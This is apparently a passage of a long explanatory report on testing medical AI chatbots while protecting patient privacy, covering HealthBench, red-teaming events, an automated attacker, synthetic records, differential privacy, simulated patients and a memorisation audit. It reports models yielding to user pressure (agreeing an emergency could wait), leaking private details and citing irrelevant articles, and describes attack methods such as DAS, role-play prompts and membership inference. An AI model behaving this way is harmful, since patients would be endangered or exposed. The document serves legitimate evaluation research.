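OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking, from 2025, scored much higher than the older GPT-4o on every version of the test. Newer models have since replaced both, but the scores OpenAI published for these two show how much results depend on which conversations are used.

| Version of HealthBench | GPT-4o | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 conversations | 32.0% | 67.2% |
| Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 0.0% | 46.2% |
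| Consensus (behaviours on which doctors agreed) | 88.7% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o scored zero on one selection and nearly 89% on another, but neither score measures the share of patients who would have received good advice from it.

Doctors working without AI scored 13% on HealthBench. They scored 31% with help from September 2024 models and 48% with help from April 2025 models, which scored 49% on their own. Brevity is probably much of the reason for the 13%, since a doctor who answers in three correct sentences still loses most of the points for completeness. Good answers can also get scores that look low. Digital Health Insights describes a reply about an unresponsive neighbour that opened with clear advice to call the emergency services and scored 77%.

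### OpenAI's wider use of doctors

HealthBench is part of OpenAI's larger human feedback programme. By 2026 doctors had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, according to the company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. At five minutes each, that would take about 58,000 hours, or roughly 30 doctors working full time for a year. The doctors mark where a response is overconfident, misses important context or should have sent someone to a doctor, and OpenAI turns their comments into criteria for testing later models.

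OpenAI describes the responses as examples that "reflect" how patients and clinicians use ChatGPT. That wording could describe examples that doctors wrote from scratch or examples that somebody adapted from users' conversations. The difference matters a lot for privacy, because a person or a program has to read a conversation to adapt it.

OpenAI has also extended the programme to specialist fields. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents a test developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Most earlier tests in that field concentrated on emergencies, but this one also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships.

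### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a second test, based on conversations that doctors had with ChatGPT for Clinicians, its version for health professionals. In *HealthBench Professional*, Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that they chose the conversations from 15,079 candidates and made difficult ones about 3.5 times as common as in that pool. In about a third, the doctor was trying to make the model fail. In the rest, doctors were using the product in good faith for clinical, academic or research work, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides on the paper. The final test has 525 tasks, and 190 doctors in 50 countries contributed to it.

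One doctor wrote each conversation and its criteria, a second checked that it was realistic and difficult enough, and a final review settled disagreements. As authors, the doctors knew that OpenAI would use the conversations. Neither the paper's abstract nor the slides state the terms they agreed to or how they had to handle details of real patients.

Those details matter more than the doctors' consent. Suppose a doctor at the Ohio hospital had asked ChatGPT about the man with the heart valve, found the answer poor and submitted the conversation. She could agree to publication for herself but not for him. Under HIPAA the hospital would need his authorisation or a de-identified copy. She could avoid the problem by inventing a different patient who takes the same drugs.

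Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch:

| Who or what answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 on its own | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

All the companies have since released newer models. The doctors in the comparison were specialists in the relevant field, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The scoring deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 3,000-character answer loses about three points and a model gains less by padding.

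The clinicians' product scored 11 points higher than plain GPT-5.4, almost entirely because it did better at writing documents and finding research. OpenMFM reports that both scored about 51 on questions about diagnosis and treatment, which make up about half the test, while the doctors scored 42.7. On difficult conversations held in good faith, the product and the doctors were statistically tied.

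OpenAI designed the test, supplied the grader and entered its own products, a conflict of interest that The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* also points out. Its models may have an advantage because OpenAI develops them with similar criteria from doctors. They may also be at a disadvantage because OpenAI chose difficult cases based on where its own recent models did badly, and a rival might have found other cases harder. Nobody has measured either effect. The test is public, so a competitor or a hospital could at least repeat the comparison with a different grader.

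### Two red-teaming events

Outside researchers have less money for doctors' time, and some have relied on volunteers. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical staff at one academic centre. Each table had at least one person with clinical expertise and one with computing expertise. The participants wrote realistic requests that a doctor might make, and the organisers asked them to leave out artificial provocations, such as telling the model to act as a racist doctor.

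The event produced 376 prompts. The researchers ran each one on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later on GPT-4o. Medically trained reviewers read all 1,504 responses, two to each response, with a third to settle disagreements. They judged 20.1% inappropriate. The rate was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, the oldest model, and between 16.5% and 20.4% for the others. About half of the inappropriate responses contained factual errors or inventions, a third showed bias, and just under a quarter could have harmed a patient who followed them. (Some had more than one fault.)

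For 81 of the prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable response and at least one newer version did not. Many of these failures could be due to chance rather than the updates. If failures had fallen at random, three newer versions that each failed on 16% to 20% of prompts would have produced about 127 such cases. The 81 cases are still a good reason for a hospital to repeat its tests after an update, because an overall improvement can hide new mistakes on particular questions.

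*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the second event, held in August 2024 at the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference. The 46 participants, 18 of whom had clinical backgrounds, worked in 12 groups. In each group, a clinician first described their work. The group then spent about two hours asking chatbots questions that this work might raise, and recorded any answer that could cause harm.

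The groups reported 32 prompts with harmful answers. The organisers tried them again two to four months later, and 27 of the 37 failures they could retest on the same model (73%) recurred. Some of the rest may have disappeared because the company had changed the model, and others because a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. Balazadeh and colleagues warn that nobody can calculate from the event how common harmful answers are, because the groups recorded only failures.

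### An automated attacker

A program can continue red-teaming after volunteers finish a two-hour session. Pan and colleagues call theirs DAS, for "dynamic, automatic and systematic". DAS is the attacker that turned 94% of correct exam answers wrong. They also tested it on 192 conversations from HealthBench. For each conversation, DAS looked for a criterion the model had satisfied, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and changed the conversation to try to make the model violate it. It succeeded 76% of the time on average against the six models that had scored best.

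DAS also led models to reveal private information in 86% of its scenarios, and misleading cues changed their recommendations in 81% of the tests for bias. An automated checker found invented or false medical statements in more than 74% of widely used models' responses to a fixed set of questions that involved no attack.

The attacks succeed so often partly because the attacker gets five rounds. With a 43% chance in each, it would succeed 94% of the time. A 43% failure rate under pressure is still bad, but it is a better comparison for a patient who pushes back once. The researchers also checked DAS against board-certified clinicians and report close agreement. Such checks are important because a program that adds details to a medical question can inadvertently change the right answer, and would then count a correct reply as a failure.

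### Was privacy the reason?

| Project | What stood in for patient data | Reasons the developers or researchers give |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Synthetic conversations and adversarial tests | Realism, doctors' priorities, room for models to improve |
| HealthBench Professional | Conversations that doctors wrote | Testing the tasks clinicians really bring to ChatGPT |
| Chang and colleagues | New synthetic notes, and scenarios from the doctors' experience | Saving participants' time, publishing an open set of prompts |
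| Balazadeh and colleagues | Questions that clinicians drew from their work | Finding failures that developers would not recognise |
| Pan and colleagues | Exam questions, HealthBench conversations and new test dialogues | Fixed tests go out of date, and expert review is slow |

Privacy does not appear in the last column, so not all of this work should be counted as a second choice that the law forced on researchers. They would want invented cases even without HIPAA, because such cases are quick to write, easy to vary, and can be published.

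The law did narrow the choice, though. The first event used ordinary versions of ChatGPT, and a doctor who pasted in a real patient's notes would probably have broken HIPAA. Participants could paste in the synthetic notes without that risk. The notes included made-up names and other identifying details, so they also tested whether the model would warn that such information doesn't belong in a public chatbot. Chang and colleagues found that no version ever did. Invented patients are better for privacy tests because a successful attack exposes no real person's information.

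Researchers can also keep invented cases and reuse them. Chang and colleagues could run their prompts on GPT-4o the following September without asking anyone's permission, whereas a vendor would normally have to delete the real warfarin exchange when its contract ended.

### What doctors notice and engineers miss

At the 2024 workshop, somebody asked a model about "metamorphosia". It answered as if the word were "metamorphosis" and explained how caterpillars become butterflies. An engineer could easily have found the answer reasonable, but a doctor would recognise a misspelling of metamorphopsia, a symptom in which straight lines look bent, which can be a sign of retinal disease.

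Other mistakes were harder to spot because the answers read well. One group told GPT-4o to act as a joint-replacement surgeon and described a 79-year-old woman with knee pain and a shooting pain down the back of her leg. GPT-4o recommended a knee replacement, although the shooting pain suggested a trapped nerve. At the earlier event, a model stated that a woman whose ECG lacked a particular change could not be having the kind of heart attack that causes it. The change can take hours to appear, as the clinical reviewer pointed out, so a patient sent home based on the first ECG could die.

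Doctors also need time for this. Chang and colleagues describe many of the faults as subtle and slow to verify. Some responses cited real articles, with the right authors and journal, that had nothing to do with the claim. Catching this required looking up each article and reading it.

The engineers contributed ways to phrase the prompts. Participants found that models often answered correctly when asked directly about a bad practice but went along with it when it was part of a task. Groups also repeated a request with only the patient's race changed, which can reveal bias that neither answer shows alone. In one case, the model's plan after a fall included pain relief for a white patient but not for a Black one.

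### What neither can invent

The first event's doctors could base prompts on patients they had treated, so some real experience got into the test, but only as the doctors remembered it. A doctor remembers the cases that surprised her and the errors that somebody noticed. If a patient followed bad advice, felt worse and went to another hospital, the doctor may never have heard about it.

Many chatbot failures also lie outside a doctor's experience. The Ohio chatbot's mistake may have come from the two dates in the man's medication list. A doctor inventing a test patient would probably write "takes warfarin", since that is the medically important fact. An engineer might know that the software sends the whole medication list, but not that the nurses at this hospital record a pause in treatment as a pair of dates. A pharmacist and an engineer who worked on the same chatbot might come up with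 a test case that includes the dates, if they thought to look at some real lists first. HealthBench Professional would not help them with this because it leaves out work inside electronic health records.

Invented cases can also miss how patients write. A doctor playing a patient knows which facts matter and will tend to include them, while a real patient may spend four lines on the church steps and never mention the heart valve. A language model can play the patient instead. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* repeated an experiment on real people with simulated ones for comparison. But a simulation that starts from a tidy case description may also include facts that a real patient would leave out.

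### Difficult questions and failure rates

To estimate how often a chatbot fails in use, a developer has to know what people ask and how often the chatbot fails on each kind of question:

failure rate in use = sum over all kinds of question of (share of real conversations × failure rate for that kind)

A test made of invented cases can, at best, measure how often a model fails on each kind of case, not how common each kind is in practice. The overall score on HealthBench Professional therefore can't be read as a failure rate in ordinary clinical use. Suppose 10% of the candidate conversations were difficult. Making them 3.5 times as common brings them to 35% of the final test. A model that fails on 40% of difficult conversations and 2% of the others would then fail on about 15% of the test, but on only about 6% of the candidates. Anyone who knew the 3.5 figure could correct for that step,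 but the result would describe the conversations that doctors had submitted, many of them attempts to break the model, rather than what clinicians ordinarily ask.

A program could count how many real conversations concern a topic such as painkillers or chest pain without showing anyone the text, so researchers could learn how common each topic is with little loss of privacy. The failure rate measured for each topic would still be too high, because test writers choose hard questions within a topic too. The rule of three doesn't help either, because the invented conversations aren't a random sample of what patients write.

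OpenAI has one figure closer to ordinary use. Before it released ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried 6,924 conversations in their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. That result is consistent with a score of 59 on a test full of difficult cases. In November 2026 the company announced better clinical answers in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, and Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, put "99% Clinical Safety Benchmarks" in the headline. The meaning of any such percentage depends on which conversations it covers and who chose them.

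Even at 99.6%, there were about 28 responses out of 6,924 that doctors did not rate safe and accurate. At that rate, a million clinicians asking one question each would receive 4,000 such responses. The true number could well be higher, because a busy doctor rating an answer is unlikely to look up every reference. The questions also came from doctors. A doctor who types "71M, mechanical valve, on warfarin, OK for ibuprofen?" has already recognized the danger and included the relevant details, whereas the man with the swollen knee only wanted to know what to take.

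## Synthetic records and simulated patients

Doctors can write only a limited number of test cases, so developers also use software to invent patients, as OpenAI did for some of HealthBench's conversations. A program can produce a hundred thousand medical records overnight or hold a thousand conversations with a chatbot. Whether this puts anyone's privacy at risk depends on what real data went into the program.

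### Three ways to invent a patient

Synthea, a free program, generates medical records by simulating people's lives from birth. Its rules, based on public statistics and medical guidelines, determine each person's illnesses and prescriptions. It doesn't need any individual's records, so it can't reveal them. But the records it generates contain only what the rules provide for. No rule covers how nurses at the Ohio hospital record a pause in warfarin, so no Synthea record would include the line "hold 27 Feb for colonoscopy, resume 4 Mar".

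A developer can instead train a model on real records and have it generate new ones. The new records could reproduce the nurses' habit of recording two dates, but they could also repeat details of the man with the heart valve.

A language model can play the patient in tests of a chatbot. The developer gives the model a description of a case, and it answers the chatbot's questions in character.

| Product | Real data it needs | Remaining privacy risk |
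|---|---|---|
| Records from rules | Public statistics | Practically none |
| Records from a trained model | Usually thousands of patients' records | The model may repeat a record, or reveal that it trained on one |
| Simulated patient | None if the case is invented, otherwise a real chart or real chats | Whoever runs the model receives the description, and the answers may repeat it |

### Membership inference

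Even a model that never repeats a record can reveal whose records it was trained on. *Membership inference* tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose an addiction clinic trains a note-writing model and shares it. Someone with a copy of a man's discharge note feeds it to the model and measures its *perplexity*, which is low when the model predicts the text easily. (A perplexity of 10 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice between ten equally likely words.) If similar notes from elsewhere score about 14 and his note scores 6, the model was probably trained on his note, which would mean he was a patient at the clinic.

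*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) points out that earlier studies of clinical models mostly assumed an attacker who already had at least part of the patient's note. Needing the note narrows the threat, but a former employer or a relative might well have an old hospital letter.

Membership inference tests often fail on models trained on huge amounts of web text, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). Some apparent successes came from comparing unlike texts. For example, if all the training notes dated from 2015 and the notes not used in training dated from 2020, the test might detect only the year. Models that are trained further on a small dataset are much more vulnerable, because they often train on the same records several times. A hospital that builds its own note generator is likely to train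 it this way.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect what comes out. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a generator and printing 10,000 synthetic notes. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

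The smaller ε is, the less the output depends on whether the man's note was included. The term δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. Developers usually achieve the guarantee during training by capping each record's influence on each update to the model and then adding random noise.

The formula also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the man's note was in the data. Ignoring δ, seeing the output can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 2, that is 7.4, so even odds can rise to at most 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%.

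| ε | e^ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 13% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 75% |

Researchers who work with medical text often set epsilon, the privacy parameter in differential privacy, between 2 and 8. At 8, the formal guarantee offers almost no protection against an attacker who already strongly suspects that a patient's record was used. Actual attacks usually succeed far less than the guarantee allows, but the evidence for this comes from experiments rather than the guarantee itself.

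The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If it covers single notes and the man has three in the dataset, his ε is three times as large. If ε is 2 per note, his is 6, and e^6 is about 400.

### Leakage and usefulness in synthetic notes

In *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on about 122,000 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a version of the Boston hospital collection. Their system, Term2Note, splits each note into sections, extracts the medical terms and writes new sections around them. It can also scramble the terms before writing, a step that has a separate privacy guarantee.

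To measure leakage, the researchers planted five *canaries*, invented sequences containing names, addresses and similar details, and repeated each one 100 times in the training data. Without differential privacy, three of the five appeared in the synthetic notes. At ε = 8, none did. With only five canaries, though, a true leak rate as high as 45% would still produce no leaks one time in twenty. More convincing evidence comes from ranking the canaries by perplexity among 10,000 candidates, with first place meaning the easiest to predict. The canaries ranked 1st without differential privacy and 3,425th with it.

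Wu and colleagues measured usefulness by training a classifier to assign notes to 20 broad diagnosis groups and testing it on real notes. Macro F1 again weights every group equally, while micro F1 pools all the predictions, so common diagnoses affect it most.

| Notes used to train the classifier | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 57.0 | 30.8 |
| Synthetic, no privacy noise | 49.2 | 21.9 |
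| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 52.3 | 26.5 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5 | 54.8 | 29.0 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2 | 51.9 | 23.1 |

The synthetic notes generated without any noise scored lowest, even though stronger privacy should make notes less useful. The evaluation used only 204 real notes, so much of the variation between the synthetic versions may be chance, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are unstable. In every row, however, the macro score is further below its real-note value, in percentage terms, than the micro score, which suggests that rarer groups are affected more. At ε = 2, the macro score is 25% lower and the micro score 9% lower.

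Even these figures show little about rare conditions, because "diseases of the circulatory system" is a single group that doesn't separate out patients with mechanical valves. More than half the notes in a large MIMIC-IV sample contained at least one medical term found in no other note. Differential privacy is designed to suppress such details. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man's odd pair of warfarin dates appears anywhere in the synthetic notes without his note, including it at ε = 2 can raise that chance to at most about 7 in 1,000. A failure that depends on one unusual record will therefore almost certainly be lost, although a habit shared by 200 patients can survive because removing any one of them changes little.

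The synthetic notes also contained mistakes. Two doctors reviewed 20 notes each, and one found nothing clinically wrong in 45% of them. The mistakes included conflicting medications and a note that described omeprazole, a stomach medicine, as an antibiotic. If a chatbot gives bad advice after reading such a note, a tester has to work out whether the chatbot or the note caused the error.

A less formal approach is to have a language model rewrite each record. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared this with the alternatives in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), using Synthea records in place of real ones. They took 5,000 records and added 100 canaries, each with an invented drug name such as "Mabsartinib" and each appearing between 1 and 64 times. They then trained two open-weight models on differently treated versions of the data and measured how well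 each model predicted the invented drug names and the ordinary records.

Training directly on the records produced the most capable models, but they leaked heavily. Removing names and addresses hardly helped because the secret was a drug name, which the filter left in place. Differential privacy at ε = 8 protected the secrets well but reduced capability more than most of the other methods did. Asking a model to invent plausible replacements for any details rare enough to identify the patient gave the best balance of privacy and capability, but it offers no formal privacy guarantee.

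Rewriting a record can also make it a worse test case. In the published example, the patient has high blood pressure and tooth decay, and the model replaced Mabsartinib with imatinib, a cancer drug. The change improves privacy, but the record no longer makes medical sense. With the same instruction, the model would probably leave warfarin in the man's chart, since it is common, but might well change the valve or the two dates.

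Reading the rewritten records isn't enough to tell whether they will be useful. When Zhao and colleagues had another model grade them, its privacy scores closely tracked the measured leakage (a correlation of 0.89), but its quality scores were negatively correlated with the capability of models trained on the records (−0.64).

### The Oxford trial

Simulated patients raise fewer privacy problems, but they are useful only if they behave like real people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, tested whether they do. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

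Between August and October 2024, 1,298 British adults each worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly search engines and the NHS website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
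|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing the level of care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

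The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they worked alone, partly because people left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. People then missed about half of the relevant conditions the models did mention. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, only a third of them correct, and people were poor at picking the right one. The models also gave inconsistent advice to two people who described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, telling one to lie down in a dark room and correctly telling the other to seek emergency care.

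The researchers then replaced the people with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than the real ones and mostly found different scenarios hard. When simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than another for choosing the level of care, real people scored only about 6 to 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong.

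Exam scores were no better at predicting how well people would do with a model's help. On some topics, a model answered more than 80% of licensing-exam questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

The trial's participants weren't ill or frightened, the models are now old, and the simulation used a single simple prompt. Newer models may be better at drawing out symptoms. Even with these limits, the result is a strong reason not to accept a simulator until somebody has compared it with real people.

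### Better simulators

No exact replication of the Oxford trial appears to have come out by early December 2026. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) follows up on the trial's explanation by testing whether newer models ask the key questions before giving advice. It calls the difference between a patient's first message and a tidy medical case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, the referral letter and the history alone led to the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. The Ohio chatbot could have narrowed the gap by asking the man whether he had hit his head.

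The wording of an invented case can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated a study of ChatGPT Health. When the researchers replaced exam-style instructions with messages written the way patients write, the five models' combined triage score rose from 63.6% to 70.1%.

Other studies have measured how simulators differ from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on non-medical tasks and found the simulators too cooperative, which inflated the success rates of the software they were testing. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for real users, and used polite phrases about twice as often. Instructing the simulated users to be less polite reduced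 some of the differences. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), people identified simulated patients' answers less often than chance, although those answers were more formal and less emotionally varied than human ones. A simulator can therefore sound convincing and still differ from real patients in ways that affect test results.

One remedy is to make the simulated patient more difficult. *VeriSim* (2026) adds the noise of ordinary communication, which lowered medical models' scores by about 16 to 22 points. This shows that tidy cases inflate the models' scores, but the size of the drop depends on how much noise the developers chose to add.

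In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on the people who used three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya. Local experts looked at samples of real conversations and corrected the simulated users until they seemed representative. The researchers also had to instruct the simulated users to push back, because simulators otherwise tend to agree with the chatbot. Over more than 5,000 turns, they found that models would recognise an emergency and then give way when the user played it down. One model agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child had an ear infection and had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis.

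Some of the researchers work for UserTrace, which makes the simulator, so they have an interest in its success. The failure they found is still real and worth fixing. The exercise also needed real patients' words, since someone with lawful access had to read the samples.

A simulator could learn directly from people's messages instead. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares simulators trained this way with ones that only play a role, and evaluates them by how well the resulting assistants work with real people. That is a better test than whether the simulator sounds human. But in medicine the training messages would come from patients, and the simulator could memorise them, just as a note generator can.

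### Planted secrets in MedPriv-Bench

Invented data exposes no one. It also helps test whether a chatbot reveals private details from a patient's file, because the tester knows exactly which secrets the file contains. For *MEDPRIV-BENCH*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) added invented sensitive facts, such as suicidal thoughts or living in a car, to published case reports. They asked medical questions that a model could answer better by using those facts, and counted how often the answer disclosed at least one. The full set contains 2,938 cases, and the main comparison of nine models used 738.

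| Model and protection | Answers that leaked | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, none | 70.2% | 4.89 |
| GPT-5-nano, told to protect privacy | 54.6% | 4.88 |
| GPT-5-nano, told to protect privacy and use at most 100 words | 14.8% | 4.53 |
| Med42-v2-8B (a medical model), none | 85.5% | 3.87 |
| Med42-v2-8B, trained on careful answers | 50.5% | 4.25 |
| Med42-v2-8B, random noise in word choice | 31.3% | 3.03 |

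The noise, a form of differential privacy applied to each word as the model writes, made the answers much less useful. The word limit offered a far better trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Instructions alone did not reliably prevent leaks, and Qwen 3.6 leaked at almost the same rate with and without them.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the automatic judge. On 350 answers that people also checked, the judge found leaks in 63.7%, while the human raters found them in 47.3%. It undercounted leaks in GPT-5-nano's long answers, reporting 28% where people found 41%. GPT-5-nano was clearly the safest of the seven models checked by the judge's count, but level with three others by the human count.

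Some of these leaks may also be proper. For example, a doctor arranging injections that must stay cold needs to know that the patient lives in a car. Guan and colleagues link such disclosures to HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, but that standard doesn't apply when a provider receives information to treat the patient. The benchmark measures whether a model discloses a fact, so a hospital would also have to consider who is asking before calling the disclosure a breach.

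### When privacy law still applies

Patient records that Synthea generates are outside HIPAA and the GDPR because they are not about real people. If a record happens to match a real person, it still conveys no information about that person. The same is true of a simulated patient whose case a doctor made up.

Training a generator on real records is a use of those records, whatever the generator produces. HIPAA lets a hospital use protected health information to create de-identified data without asking patients, which probably covers training a generator for that purpose. A vendor can do the same only if its business associate agreement allows it. In Europe, the GDPR requires the hospital to have a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception before training starts.

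The synthetic notes themselves must then qualify as de-identified or anonymous. Under HIPAA, the natural route is Expert Determination, and an expert could cite the value of ε, the results of membership inference tests and a search for copied passages. None of these is conclusive, since neither HIPAA nor the GDPR specifies an acceptable ε. A synthetic note that reproduces the man's real dates and town could still be PHI, even if the other 9,999 notes are harmless. Under the GDPR, the hospital would have to ask whether anyone could reasonably identify a patient from the notes. If it also shares the generator, it would have to apply the regulators' test for anonymous models to that.

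Contracts can also extend to simulated patients. *DischargeBench* (2026) uses simulated patients built from MIMIC-IV records to test chatbots that explain discharge instructions. The records are de-identified, but only approved researchers who sign a data use agreement can obtain the simulated patients. The Ohio hospital would need a BAA with an outside company if it pasted the man's chart into a prompt so that the company's model could simulate him.

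### Finding failures and counting them

Synthetic records work well for checking that software displays a chart correctly, that an update hasn't brought back a known error, or that a model gives two patients the same advice when only their race differs. Testers can use simulated patients to search for failures that take several turns to appear, such as a model backing down under pressure, and can rerun the tests after every update. A single failure in any of these tests is informative, however unusual the invented patient is.

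Simulated patients, like cases invented by doctors, can't establish how often a failure happens to real patients, or which groups it affects most, unless somebody has checked them against real use. Running more simulations reduces the margin of error but doesn't correct a bias in the simulation. The 300 simulated conversations in the Oxford trial put the share of people who would name a relevant condition at 60.7%, plus or minus 5.5 points. With 30,000 conversations, the margin would have shrunk to about half a point, but the estimate would still have been at least 26 points too high. An estimate from 100 real people would have had a margin of about 9 points, but it would have been centred on roughly the right figure.

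## Stanford and MedPerf: sending the model to the records

A developer that needs real patients' records can test its model on the computers that already hold them and take away only the results. Researchers at Stanford did this in 2026 with one large set of family doctors' notes. An international group has run the same 41 models this way at hospitals on six continents.

### What a model revealed about its training patients

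In June 2026, the Stanford researchers reported in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* how much a language model trained on patients' notes reveals about those patients. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model anyone can download, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of 192 small family practices. The notes still contained names and dates. Every patient's history included depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion. The researchers chose these patients because a leak would harm them most, so the results are closer to a worst case than to an average.

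Stanford's review board waived consent. Minimal risk is harder to show with records this sensitive, and the argument for it rests largely on the use of a closed computing environment. No clinical text left that environment, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which judged the results, ran as a secure version approved to handle PHI.

In each test the researchers gave their model a few facts about a real patient and had it write a note. GPT-5 then judged whether the note disclosed one of the six diagnoses. The researchers scored the results by AUROC, the chance that the model's output ranks a random patient who has the diagnosis above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Because a model can predict some diagnoses from age and sex alone, the researchers repeated the tests on similar patients whose notes the model had not been trained on.

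| What the person asking already knows | Average AUROC | Gain from the patient being in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus part of the medication list | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The last row contains only what an appointment reminder might show, with no medical facts. With those details, AUROC reached 0.82 for HIV and 0.91 for abortion. About 96% of the notes contained at least one run of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) copied exactly from the patient's records. On average, those notes drew on 2.8 of the patient's earlier notes, so the details of one appointment could expose text from several others.

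When the model's note said a patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time. But about half the patients in that test had had one, compared with 7.8% of all training patients. About 80% of such statements would be true in the full training group if the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same. That is still more than accurate enough to harm a woman whose relative looks for this information about her.

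Some of the copying was harmless, so a hospital that counted every copied passage as a breach would overstate the danger. Boilerplate such as "negative for chest pain" made up 36% of the copied tokens, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes.

Models are more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data, and doctors create repetition by copying old notes into new ones. Of the copied passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Tonekaboni and colleagues add that larger models tend to memorise more, and that text seen early in training seems less likely to be retained than text seen later. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by removing duplicates and planning the order of the training data. A filter on the model's output can block known leaks, but the text remains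 in the model and a persistent user may get round the filter.

The figures come from one model and one set of notes, and the researchers tested the model before the training that turns a text generator into a chatbot. That training might suppress copying, or it might make the model more willing to answer a direct question about somebody's HIV status.

### Looking for leaks means opening the records

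The researchers could not have done this audit without the records they were trying to protect. They needed real visit dates to write the prompts, the training notes to recognise copied text, and each patient's diagnoses to tell a disclosure from a mistake. They also needed the records of patients outside the training data for comparison.

People had to read the output too. On a sample of 300 generated notes, GPT-5 agreed with a human reader 85% of the time. It missed no disclosures, but 19 of the 51 it reported were false alarms, mostly because it had inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. The researchers therefore checked all 1,084 reported disclosures in the model's notes that rested only on symptoms, and overturned 890. If they had kept people from reading the text to protect privacy, they would have published inflated leak rates.

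Planted secrets, like those in the Term2Note experiment, avoid part of the problem, but the tester has to decide how often to repeat the invented text. Term2Note's secrets appeared 100 times each, while a real patient's history may appear twice or twenty times. The Stanford method measures what a model memorised about actual patients, rather than whether it memorises invented text repeated as often as the tester chose.

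The Stanford team has published its code, so another hospital could run the same audit on its own model and release only the rates, which outsiders would have to take largely on trust. The Stanford paper contains no real examples of leaked text, since printing them would have repeated the leak. The trained model also needs protection, because anyone who obtains a copy can extract some of the notes.

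### Possible leaks and plausible ones

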